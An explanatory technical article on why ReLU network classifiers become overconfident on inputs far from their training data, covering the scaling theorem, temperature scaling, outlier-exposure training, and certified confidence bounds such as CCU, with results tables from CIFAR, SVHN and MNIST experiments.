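# Remedies for Overconfident Predictions of ReLU Networks Far from Their Training Data

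## Why does a ReLU network grow more confident far from its training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of K fixed classes, such as labeling a photograph as a cat, dog or ship. A neural-network classifier also gives each class a probability, and people often use the largest one to judge how far to trust the answer. This probability is an unreliable guide for inputs that differ from the training data. For example, a network trained to tell ten kinds of object apart will usually still put most of its probability on one of them when given random noise.

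ReLU units are very common in image classifiers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's top predicted probability approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. Researchers have since tried many remedies, including training the network on noise images, averaging several networks, treating the weights as uncertain, replacing the output layer, and attaching a separate detector. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2024, and most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers.

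### From an input to a confidence

A neural network passes its input x, a list of d numbers, through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU layer that function is max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A variant, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead. The output of the last hidden layer is the feature vector. From it the output layer, which has weights and biases but no ReLU, computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

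p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Confidence means the largest of these probabilities. If k is the winning class, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_k) gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + the sum over all other classes j of exp(−(z_k − z_j)))

so only the gaps between logits matter. When all the logits are equal, every class gets probability 1/K. This is uniform confidence, and it is what one would want from a classifier that has no evidence either way. When the winner leads by 7, confidence is 0.9991 with two classes and at least 0.992 with ten. The exponential is what makes moderate gaps in the logits look like near certainty.

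The next ingredient is the shape of the function that produces the logits. At any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its value through) or off (it outputs zero). Hold that on/off pattern fixed and every ReLU becomes multiplication by 1 or by 0. The whole stack of layers then collapses into a single matrix and a single vector of constants:

z = Vx + c

A function of this form is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The set of inputs on which one such function holds is a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary, where it switches between on and off, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. There are finitely many regions because N hidden units allow at most 2^N on/off patterns.

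Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are affine, so they don't affect this argument. Max pooling and leaky ReLU only switch between affine pieces. "ReLU network" here means any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU, leaky ReLU or max pooling.

### The scaling theorem

Hein and colleagues assume that, within each linear region, no two classes have the same row of V. They prove that, for every input x outside a set of zero volume, some class's probability at the scaled input ax tends to 1 as a grows without limit. The proof has three steps.

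First, the scaled input eventually stays in one region. As a increases, ax moves along a ray away from the origin. The ray cannot re-enter a region it has left, because regions are convex and the whole stretch between two visits would lie in that region. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some scale the crossings stop, and the last region must be unbounded.

Second, each logit changes linearly with a inside that last region. The logit of class k at ax is a(v_k · x) + c_k, where v_k is the row of V for class k.

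Third, take the class k with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class j is

a(v_k − v_j) · x + (c_k − c_j)

As a grows, the first term grows in proportion to it while the constants stay fixed, so every exponential in the confidence formula shrinks to zero and confidence tends to 1. The winning class is unique unless (v_k − v_j) · x is exactly zero. For distinct rows, this happens only on a flat slice of input space with no volume, so the result holds for almost every x.

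The slopes in the outermost regions are by-products of fitting the data further in, and nothing in training corrects them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a network extends its last affine piece indefinitely when extrapolating, because no examples outside the training domain force another bend.

The ray does not have to start at the origin. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It tracked their confidence along random directions starting from images in a different set, CIFAR-100, and averaged over 100 such paths. Even the networks that began with low confidence on these images converged to maximal confidence, with two exceptions: the paper's own model, designed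 to avoid the problem, and a model called GOOD, whose behaviour is explained below.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that the theorem also holds when only one coordinate of the input increases and the rest stay fixed. This case matters for tables of measurements, where a single blood value entered in the wrong unit would produce such an input. Their condition is stricter: in the final region, V must have no zero entries, and the column for the growing coordinate must have no duplicates.

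### A worked example, and why rescaling does not help

In a two-class example, the ray lies in its final region for a ≥ 3, where the larger logit exceeds the smaller by 0.4a − 1. The table shows the confidence before and after dividing both logits by 2.

| Scale a | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence, logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.971 |
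| 37.5 | 14 | 0.999999 | 0.9991 |

Temperature scaling, the most popular way of correcting a classifier's probabilities, divides the logits by a positive constant T before the softmax. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace it to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958; Guo and colleagues made it standard for neural networks in 2017. After training the classifier, one picks the T that minimises the cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best T is unique if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. Accuracy does not change, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits.

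Temperature scaling works well for making stated probabilities match observed frequencies on data like the training data. Farther away, it only delays the rise in confidence. In the example, a temperature of 2 moves the point where confidence reaches 0.9991 from a = 20 to a = 37.5, and for any fixed T the logit gap still grows linearly with a. Only an infinite T would hold confidence down everywhere, and it would do so on the training data as well. The ratio of the gap to the temperature would level off if the temperature grew in proportion to a, but a single constant fitted to familiar data does not grow with a.

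Temperature scaling may even make overconfidence worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) reports an example on real images, where the shift is much milder than in the theorem. It applies temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays unchanged to another. All the fitted values were below 1 (between 0.746 and 0.820) because the two networks had been slightly underconfident on the first collection. On the second, confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and disease, while the overall calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction.

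A reject option doesn't solve the problem either. If the system refuses to answer whenever confidence is below 0.95, then in the example it accepts every input beyond a = 9.9, and its confidence keeps growing with distance. Raising the threshold moves the crossing point outwards, but the system then refuses more ordinary inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes a related loss of information. Once the softmax has saturated, an input at distance d from the decision boundary and one at distance 10d get practically the same score, so no threshold on that score can separate them. Hein and colleagues concluded that changing only the classifier's output can't remove the problem, and that the architecture has to change.

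### When the condition fails

The theorem assumes that the rows of V differ, but its proof requires only that the winning row be unique in the final region, so two losing classes may share a slope. If two classes tie for the largest slope, they divide the probability between them in a proportion fixed by their constants, and confidence settles below 1. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output was constant.

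One natural way for the rows of V to be identical is for every unit in the last hidden layer to switch off along a ray, which makes the feature vector zero and V the zero matrix. The logits then equal the biases of the output layer at any scale, and if those biases are close to one another, confidence stays near 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found this in GOOD, a network trained to keep a proved upper bound on its confidence low around images from outside the task. Every input to its last layer of ReLUs was negative in all the outer regions they examined, but they note that nothing guarantees the same in other directions. Leaky ReLU units never switch off completely, so they cannot keep confidence low in this way.

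Ulmer and Cinà looked for violations of their condition on a toy problem, two interleaved crescents of points in the plane. About 6.3% of the plotted points had a V with a zero entry, all of them in one outer region. Their networks' scores also kept changing along decision boundaries, where the top two classes stay tied at any distance.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves like ReLU for very large positive and negative inputs. A GELU network has no exactly linear regions, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. Rocha and colleagues have since measured small GELU networks trained to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without bound in both directions, and one network that they evaluated at 200 and −200 was following straight lines by then. These networks predict a number and have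 no softmax, so the result suggests but does not prove that the logits of GELU classifiers also grow, which would make them more confident far from their training data.

### What the limit leaves out

The theorem concerns inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a photograph multiplied by 20 is no longer a valid image, and Hein and colleagues say that their result does not apply to images directly. But when they scaled noise and clipped it back into the valid range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on nearly all of it, so scaling can be a problem on bounded inputs too.

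On the unfamiliar images that a deployed system is likely to meet, a network's typical behaviour can be to lose confidence, the opposite of what the theorem suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly altered inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs moved away from the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that constant gives every class the same probability. They propose that unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the directions that the weight matrices amplify, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers and the biases come to dominate the output.

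I see no contradiction between the two results. Scaling an input makes the signal in the last layers larger (unless the units switch off), whereas Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs without increasing their size, and their theoretical analysis confines inputs to a ball of radius 1. Rocha and colleagues also hold that each result is correct in its own regime. But the drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. The drift is also too weak to rely on. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise images, which is lower than the 0.949 on its own test images but far above the 0.1 that uniform confidence would give.

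### Measuring the failure

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes OOD detection as the task of classifying in-distribution inputs correctly while flagging inputs that belong to none of the known categories. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 photographs do for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far OOD inputs, such as noise or house numbers from the SVHN dataset, clearly do not. A heavily scaled input is an extreme case of far OOD.

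Papers on this problem often report three measures. Mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set, and it should be low on OOD data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input, where the score is often the confidence. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

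On SVHN, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an MMC of 0.800 and an AUROC of 0.850. Despite that AUROC, its FPR95 was 0.783, meaning that a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the SVHN house numbers. The figures were slightly better on CIFAR-100, the near OOD set (0.764, 0.856 and 0.715), so the network was no better at rejecting the house numbers, even though they are plainly less like its training images.

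Scaled inputs are even worse for a detector based on confidence. As the scale grows, the network's confidence on each input eventually exceeds its confidence on any test image where that confidence is below 1, so AUROC falls towards 0, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and FPR95 rises to 1.

### What would count as a remedy

Proposed remedies have different aims, and a proof that one of them works can mean much less than it appears to. The weakest aim is to hold confidence below 1 however far the input moves. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this for two-class problems by replacing the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over them, even if only in the last layer. As the input grows, the logit and the uncertainty about it both grow, and their ratio levels off. *An Infinite-Feature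 Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) points out that the resulting limit is a constant below 1 and not necessarily the ideal one. If confidence levelled off at 0.98, a detector based on it would still rank far-away inputs above the average CIFAR-10 test image in the example above.

A more demanding aim is uniform confidence, 1/K for every class, in the limit far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues treat this as the right limit because the classifier has had no data in those regions. Radial basis networks, whose units respond to the distance from stored points, reach it by construction. If confidence is uniform in the limit, a simple threshold on confidence detects inputs that are far enough away. The classifier can still be badly overconfident on near OOD inputs, which a result about the limit does not cover.

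The remaining approach leaves the class probabilities unchanged and computes a separate score to flag the input. Salehi and colleagues list several such scores, including the distance from the feature vector to the nearest class average and an "energy" computed from all the logits. Another option is to estimate the density of the training data in feature space. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, reuses a proof from an earlier model, NatPN, that this density tends to zero as almost any input is scaled up. The proof starts from the same lemma about rays. In the final region the feature vector moves away along a straight line, and the density vanishes far along that line. The same growth that makes the softmax overconfident therefore makes this score work, provided the rows of V are independent. If all the units switch off, the feature vector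 stops moving and the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, someone must also choose a threshold for a separate score and act on the result, while the network may still report a class probability of 0.9999.

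## Can training on noise and outside images teach a network to be unsure?

For images, whose pixel values are bounded, one can try to prevent overconfidence by also training the network on auxiliary outliers, which are noise or images from outside the task. Training rewards the network for giving every class equal confidence on these inputs.

### Penalising confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two versions of this idea alongside their theorem. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

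average over training images x of −log p_y(x) + λ · average over noise images z of log p_max(z)

Here p_y(x) is the probability given to the correct class and p_max(z) is the confidence on a noise image. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term is 0 when the network is certain about the noise and falls to −log K when it gives all K classes equal probability, which is −2.30 for ten classes. The constant λ balances the two terms. Hein and colleagues used λ = 1, so half of each batch is noise.

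Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had every pixel drawn at random. Raw noise has only fine detail, so the images were blurred with a Gaussian filter to add larger patches of light and dark. Blurring reduces contrast, so the pixel values were then rescaled to span the range from 0 to 1.

CEDA lowers confidence at the sampled noise images, but a small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and no feasible sample fills a space of that size. Confident predictions can survive close to a noise image on which the network is properly unsure. The second version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore replaces log p_max(z) with its largest value in a neighbourhood of z:

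the maximum of log p_max(u) over all u that differ from z by at most 0.3 in every pixel

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of ordinary size, so ACET approximates it with projected gradient descent, as adversarial training does. The search starts near a noise image. At each step, it computes how changing each pixel would affect the confidence, moves the image by 0.0075 in the direction that raises it, and pulls back any pixel that is more than 0.3 from its value in the noise image. After 40 steps, just enough to go from the centre of the ball to its edge, the training algorithm updates the weights to lower the confidence at the final point. The method assumes that the ball contains no real images of the known classes, since the two terms of the loss would otherwise conflict. This assumption is safe for generic noise.

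Hein and colleagues report that ACET takes about as much compute to train as standard adversarial training, which is far more than ordinary training. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per training image. CEDA makes two of each because it adds a noise image for every real one. ACET makes about 42 of each because its search adds 40. Neither method slows the finished classifier.

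### What noise training changed

The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 networks. "Adversarial noise" means noise images that Hein and colleagues altered to raise the networks' confidence, using a 200-step search, five times as long as the one used in training.

| Test images | MMC, plain | MMC, CEDA | MMC, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – | – |
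| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

On plain noise, both methods reach the ideal average confidence of 0.1. On adversarial noise, CEDA's rises to 0.985, while ACET's is 0.112. The search for adversarial noise can miss a confident point, so ACET's result is strong evidence of low confidence but not a guarantee. Certified methods provide that guarantee.

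Both methods also helped on the SVHN house numbers, which neither used in training, but not on CIFAR-100 or photographs of classrooms. Hein and colleagues comment that confidence is harder to reduce when the outside images are similar in structure to the training images. The other networks fit this pattern. A network trained on house numbers became better at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs with ACET (AUROC 0.938 to 0.973). One trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST improved less on handwritten letters (0.883 to 0.912), and one trained on CIFAR-100 hardly improved on CIFAR-10 (0.718 to 0.720).

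Accuracy on the original task barely changed. With ACET, the test error went from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10, from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.53% to 3.52% on SVHN. On MNIST it rose from 0.51% to 0.66%, which means few additional misclassified digits but a sizeable relative increase.

### Scaled inputs after noise training

A ReLU network trained on noise is still piecewise linear, so the theorem still applies. To see how much the training helps, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 random noise images per network and searched for the smallest scaling factor that brought the confidence on each one to 99.9%. They also clipped the scaled images and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%.

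| Training set | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% after clipping, plain | Over 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the network still becomes almost certain once the image is scaled up by a factor of more than five. On CIFAR-100, the factor did not change. Only the MNIST network comes close to solving the problem. It needs a logit gap of at least 6.9 for 99.9% confidence and reaches it only at a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵, so its logits must be practically flat in the outer regions. This happens when the last hidden layer switches off, although Hein and colleagues did not check whether that was the reason.

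The results were different when the scaled images were clipped. With the same scaling factor, ACET removed the overconfidence entirely on CIFAR-100, which makes sense because all of its noise came from the valid range. On SVHN, the network trained with ACET was still more than 95% confident about 50.2% of the clipped images. This is more worrying than it looks, because multiplying uniform noise by 50 and clipping it turns about 98% of the pixel values into 1, so these images are almost blank white.

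### Real images in place of noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, developed the same idea at the same time with real images as outliers. For CIFAR classifiers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small photographs scraped from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. Their penalty on an outlier x′ is the cross-entropy between uniform confidence and the network's prediction:

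−(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

The cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction has derivative p_k − 1/K with respect to the logit of class k, where p_k is the predicted probability of that class and K is the number of classes. Each training step on this term lowers the logits of classes whose probability is above 1/K and raises the rest, by amounts that shrink as the prediction becomes uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the term a weight of 0.5 for images.

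They mostly applied it as fine-tuning, training a classifier normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then for ten more with outliers. The method has no inner search, so it takes much less computation than ACET. The experiments typically used about 1% of the outlier collection, and the results were almost as good with only 50,000 images.

Averaged over eight kinds of OOD input, AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Three of the eight were synthetic noise or blobs, so the individual figures matter more than the averages. On CIFAR-100 images, where noise training had brought no improvement, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.933. The CIFAR-100 classifier improved only from 0.754 to 0.757 on CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier of 365 kinds of scene improved only from 0.615 to 0.631 on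 69 other kinds of scene.

Training on real outside images doesn't make training on noise redundant, either. For a classifier of Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 object classes, adding outside photographs to training raised AUROC only from 0.620 to 0.651 on images made of random values, each −1 or 1. A network trained this way is also a ReLU network, so its confidence still climbs on heavily scaled inputs.

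The paper's results depended on the choice of outliers. Using training images with added noise as outliers failed, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected nothing new. Hein and colleagues had more success with blurred noise that was not made by lightly damaging training images, but even that helped on only some of the test sets. On CIFAR-10, outliers made by a generative adversarial network, a model trained to imitate images, raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers raised it to 0.972. More varied outliers also helped, up to a point. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30 classes of CIFAR-100 worked clearly better than exposing it to ten, and further classes added little.

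Fine-tuning with outliers left the CIFAR-10 error almost unchanged (5.16% to 5.27%). Training with outliers from the start lowered the error to 4.26% and gave better outlier detection than fine-tuning, but needed more time and memory.

### Harder, softer and synthetic outliers

Later variants change either the outliers or the target. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these variants under one protocol. MixOE blends training images with outliers, and DOE transforms outliers to make them harder for the current model. DAL looks for the worst case near the outlier distribution, an idea similar to ACET's inner loop.

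Wan and colleagues propose AOE, which still trains on outliers but changes their target. They argue that a uniform target erases relations between classes that could help with detection. For example, a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but a uniform target forces a cat, dog and truck classifier to give all three classes equal probability. AOE instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature T, while a second loss term pushes that softened prediction towards uniform. T is also learned during training, and the finished classifier doesn't use it.

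Other methods use no outside images. VOS models each class as a distribution over feature vectors and samples outliers from its low-density regions. NPOS also generates outliers, but without assuming a shape for the distribution. Both train an extra two-way classifier to separate real features from synthetic ones.

The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-100 classifiers in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. The methods in the first five rows use real outliers from 597 ImageNet categories that do not overlap with any of the test sets. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of it.)

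| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.767 | 0.999 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| MixOE | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.761 | 0.723 |
| DOE | 0.755 | 0.978 | 0.725 | 0.957 |
| DAL | 0.731 | 0.989 | 0.679 | 0.971 |
| AOE | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.844 | 0.958 |
| VOS (synthetic) | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| NPOS (synthetic) | 0.754 | 0.813 | 0.733 | 0.924 |

Outlier Exposure separates Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly but does poorly on CIFAR-10. Benchmarks count both as near OOD and report the average AUROC, which is 0.883 for Outlier Exposure and 0.803 for an ordinary classifier. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore comes from Tiny ImageNet, which shares its source with the outliers. AOE's better targets raise AUROC on SVHN from 0.844 to 0.958 but don't change it on CIFAR-10. VOS, which uses no outside images, has the best result on CIFAR-10.

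Exposure looks weaker still on ImageNet-200, a larger task with 200 classes of full-size photographs. With the remaining 800 ImageNet classes as outliers, Outlier Exposure slightly improved on an ordinary classifier's near OOD average (0.833 to 0.845) but lowered the far OOD average (0.901 to 0.882). AOE recovered about half of that drop. NPOS did better than all of them on the far sets, scoring at least 0.917 on each, but scored 0.743 on the hardest near set, where Outlier Exposure reached 0.821.

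Image generators can now produce synthetic outliers as pictures. Dream-OOD, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), samples unlikely points in a space of image features and decodes them into realistic photographs with a diffusion model, a generator that builds images by removing noise step by step. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead start from the training features closest to a decision boundary and push them across it before decoding. They report an average FPR95 of 10.67% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method. Wan and colleagues did not include either method, so the table has no comparable figures for them.

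Such a generator has itself learned from a very large set of images, so these synthetic outliers still depend indirectly on outside data. *GOOD* (2025), a diffusion method, acknowledges that what the generator has learned may limit the variety of its outliers. This method is unrelated to the network of the same name that has a proved bound on its confidence.

### How closely the outliers must resemble the test inputs

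The main objection to training on outliers is that nobody knows in advance what inputs a deployed system will encounter. If the training helps only with inputs similar to those outliers, a good benchmark score may reflect a lucky choice of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found evidence against this limitation. When they trained a house-number classifier with only natural photographs as outliers, its AUROC for detecting emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998. They concluded that the training outliers need not be close to the test outliers, though it helps if the training outliers are close to the in-distribution data.

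House numbers are an easy case, however, because almost anything else looks very different from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a harder one by training a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The paper also found that ordinary Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 helped on most benchmarks but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the natural photographs used as outliers.

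This suggests that a varied set of outliers is enough when the test inputs are far from everything in the training data, provided the set includes something of their general kind. When the test inputs are close to the training classes, the outliers have to cover the particular kinds of input that appear. The CIFAR-10 column in the table above and the scene classifier's failure on unfamiliar scenes are hard to explain otherwise. The near-perfect score on Tiny ImageNet may also have a less flattering explanation. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that such detectors tend to overfit differences between datasets, such as how the images were collected or resized, and these cues disappear once the outliers come from the same source as the training data.

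Some applications have no suitable outliers. For subtle manufacturing defects, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images carry little useful information, because they don't show the kinds of differences that separate a scratched part from a good one. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where a factory can record healthy machines indefinitely but may have few examples of faults. For text, the usual substitute for outliers is a very large general collection, such as the web corpus C4.

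Training with outliers can also make a network unsure about inputs it should classify. Fog, for example, changes how a dog looks in a photograph but not its class, which is called covariate shift. When *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two CIFAR-10 networks on shifted images of the known classes, the one trained with outliers was less accurate by over 10%. Its accuracy on unshifted test images fell too. Wan and colleagues measured a much smaller loss on unshifted images, from 95.06% to 94.63%, so the harm is easy to overlook if one tests only on those.

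## Can low confidence be guaranteed across a whole region of inputs?

Training on outliers does not guarantee low confidence at inputs the training never reached, even with ACET's search around each outlier. A certificate is a proved upper bound on confidence for every input in a stated set, such as all images within a certain distance of a given noise image. The bound holds even for inputs in the set that were manipulated to raise confidence.

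A group at the University of Tübingen that includes Hein has developed three methods that give provable upper bounds on confidence. CCU's bounds cover regions far from the training data, GOOD's cover small neighbourhoods of individual out-of-distribution images, and ProoD combines both kinds.

### CCU: mixing the prediction with a uniform one

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, assume that an input comes either from the classifier's own task or from somewhere else. In the first case the softmax output is a sensible prediction, and in the second case the sensible prediction is 1/K for every class. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), takes a weighted average of the two:

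p(y|x) = [p_in(x) · s_y(x) + λ · p_out(x) · 1/K] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

Here s_y(x) is the softmax probability of class y. The density p_in(x) measures how common inputs like x are in the training data, and p_out(x) does the same for the auxiliary outliers. The constant λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The prediction is close to the ordinary softmax output where the training density dominates and close to uniform where the outlier density dominates. The averaging never changes which class is most probable.

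Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, each a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps with their own centres and widths. Training fits the bumps and the classifier together. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians over more powerful deep density models because a Gaussian's tail follows a simple formula, whereas they saw no way to control a deep model's behaviour far from its data. They measure distance after rescaling each direction by how much the training images vary along it, since raw pixel distance is a poor measure of image similarity.

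The simple tail is what makes the proof work. At a large distance D from all the centres, a data bump of width σ has a height proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), and an outlier bump of width θ has a height proportional to exp(−D²/2θ²). Their ratio is proportional to

exp(−(D²/2) · (1/σ² − 1/θ²))

If θ is larger than σ, this ratio shrinks to zero as D grows, so all the weight moves to the uniform part and confidence tends to 1/K. If the outlier bumps were narrower than the data bumps, the ratio would grow instead, and the prediction would approach the softmax output where the softmax is most overconfident. The theorem therefore requires every outlier bump to be wider than every data bump. Meinke and Hein enforce this during training by raising any outlier width that falls below twice the largest data width.

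The theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K, for any ε above 0. Reducing ε increases this distance only slowly, because the distance depends on ε through the square root of a logarithm. The result holds for any classifier and in every direction, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem allows exceptions of zero volume.

### A bound over a whole ball

The same formula yields a bound near a particular input. The softmax probability is never above 1, so one can replace s_y(x) by 1. Write b for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). With λ = 1,

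confidence ≤ (b + 1/K) / (b + 1)

For ten classes and b = 0.01, the bound is 0.11/1.01, or 0.109, close to the ideal 0.1. It rises to 0.18 at b = 0.1 and 0.55 at b = 1, so it is useful only where the outlier density clearly dominates.

Covering a ball of radius R requires an upper limit on b that holds everywhere inside it. Meinke and Hein treat each bump separately, evaluating every data bump as if the input had moved a distance R towards its centre and every outlier bump as if the input had moved R away. Usually no single input can do all of this at once, so the true confidence tends to be well below the bound. Since the limit on b grows with R, a simple numerical search finds the largest ball for which the bound stays within a chosen confidence level.

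### Attacking other detectors inside the certified balls

Meinke and Hein used these balls to test nine other detectors. For each of 200 images of uniform noise, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence cannot exceed 1.1 times the uniform value (0.11 for ten classes). They then searched inside that ball for the image that each detector would score as most familiar, using projected gradient descent with 500 steps and 50 random restarts. An attack succeeded if the detector scored the resulting image as more familiar than the median test image.

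The table shows results for CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, and the Mahalanobis detector measures distance in feature space.

| Detector | AUROC, plain uniform noise | AUROC, after attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.968 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.966 | 0.000 | 100% |
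| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 | 100% |
| ACET | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0% |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Five detectors recognise plain noise almost perfectly but failed on every attacked image. The other three, which rely on dropout, a different output layer and a generative adversarial network respectively, failed on at least 90% of them. ACET withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded on 3.0% of the noise images for SVHN and 3.5% for CIFAR-100.

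This test favours CCU, because CCU's own certificate determined the regions. The balls are also large, and some of the images the attack found lay quite far from the original noise, although no ball contained a training or test image. The shape of the region matters too. ACET did well here after training on real outside images. When Meinke and Hein instead trained it on uniform noise with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, as in its original design, the attack succeeded on 64.5% of the CIFAR-10 noise images, because the balls overlap little with the regions searched during training. The results are strong evidence that a good score on noise is a poor guide to performance on the surrounding inputs, but they don't rank the detectors fairly.

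CCU's perfect score in the table is based on the inputs the attack found. The guaranteed AUROC instead uses the proved upper bound on confidence around each OOD input. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than this bound for a random OOD input. On uniform noise, CCU's guaranteed AUROC is 0.947 for CIFAR-10, 0.987 for CIFAR-100 and 0.999 for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower because CCU gives 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11.

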